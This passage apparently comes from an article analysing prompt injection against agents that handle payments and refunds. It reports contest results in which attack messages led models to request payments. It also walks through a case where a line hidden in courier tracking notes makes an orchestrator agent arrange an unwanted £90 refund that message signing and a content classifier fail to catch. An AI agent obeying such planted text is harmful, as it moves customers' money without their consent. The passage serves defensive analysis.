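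Uchibeke's results have the same gap. At the level with the most detailed payment rules, 809 of 1,293 attack messages led all 14 models to request a payment, and every one of those requests ended in a payment to the approved recipient. Some of these payments may have been legitimate under the contest's rules, but Uchibeke does not try to judge which. Checking the recipient against a list does not show whether the account holder wanted the payment or a stranger talked the agent into it.

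Signing each message doesn't help either if the hostile text reaches the agent during a genuine user's session, as Kodathala notes. The unwanted £90 refund in the earlier example would also go through under AIP. Once a line hidden in the courier's tracking notes has caused the orchestrator to arrange the refund, the orchestrator signs a valid block with "refund for a broken lamp" as the reason. The specialist then presents an unaltered token.

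Catching this attack requires comparing the refund with what the customer asked for. A classifier could attempt this, but attacks of this kind look like ordinary business. When Kodathala ran a content-safety classifier on the eight attacks from the main test, it flagged only four. The shop could instead ask the customer to confirm the refund on a page that the agent does not control, but this would add a step for everyone whose refund was genuine.
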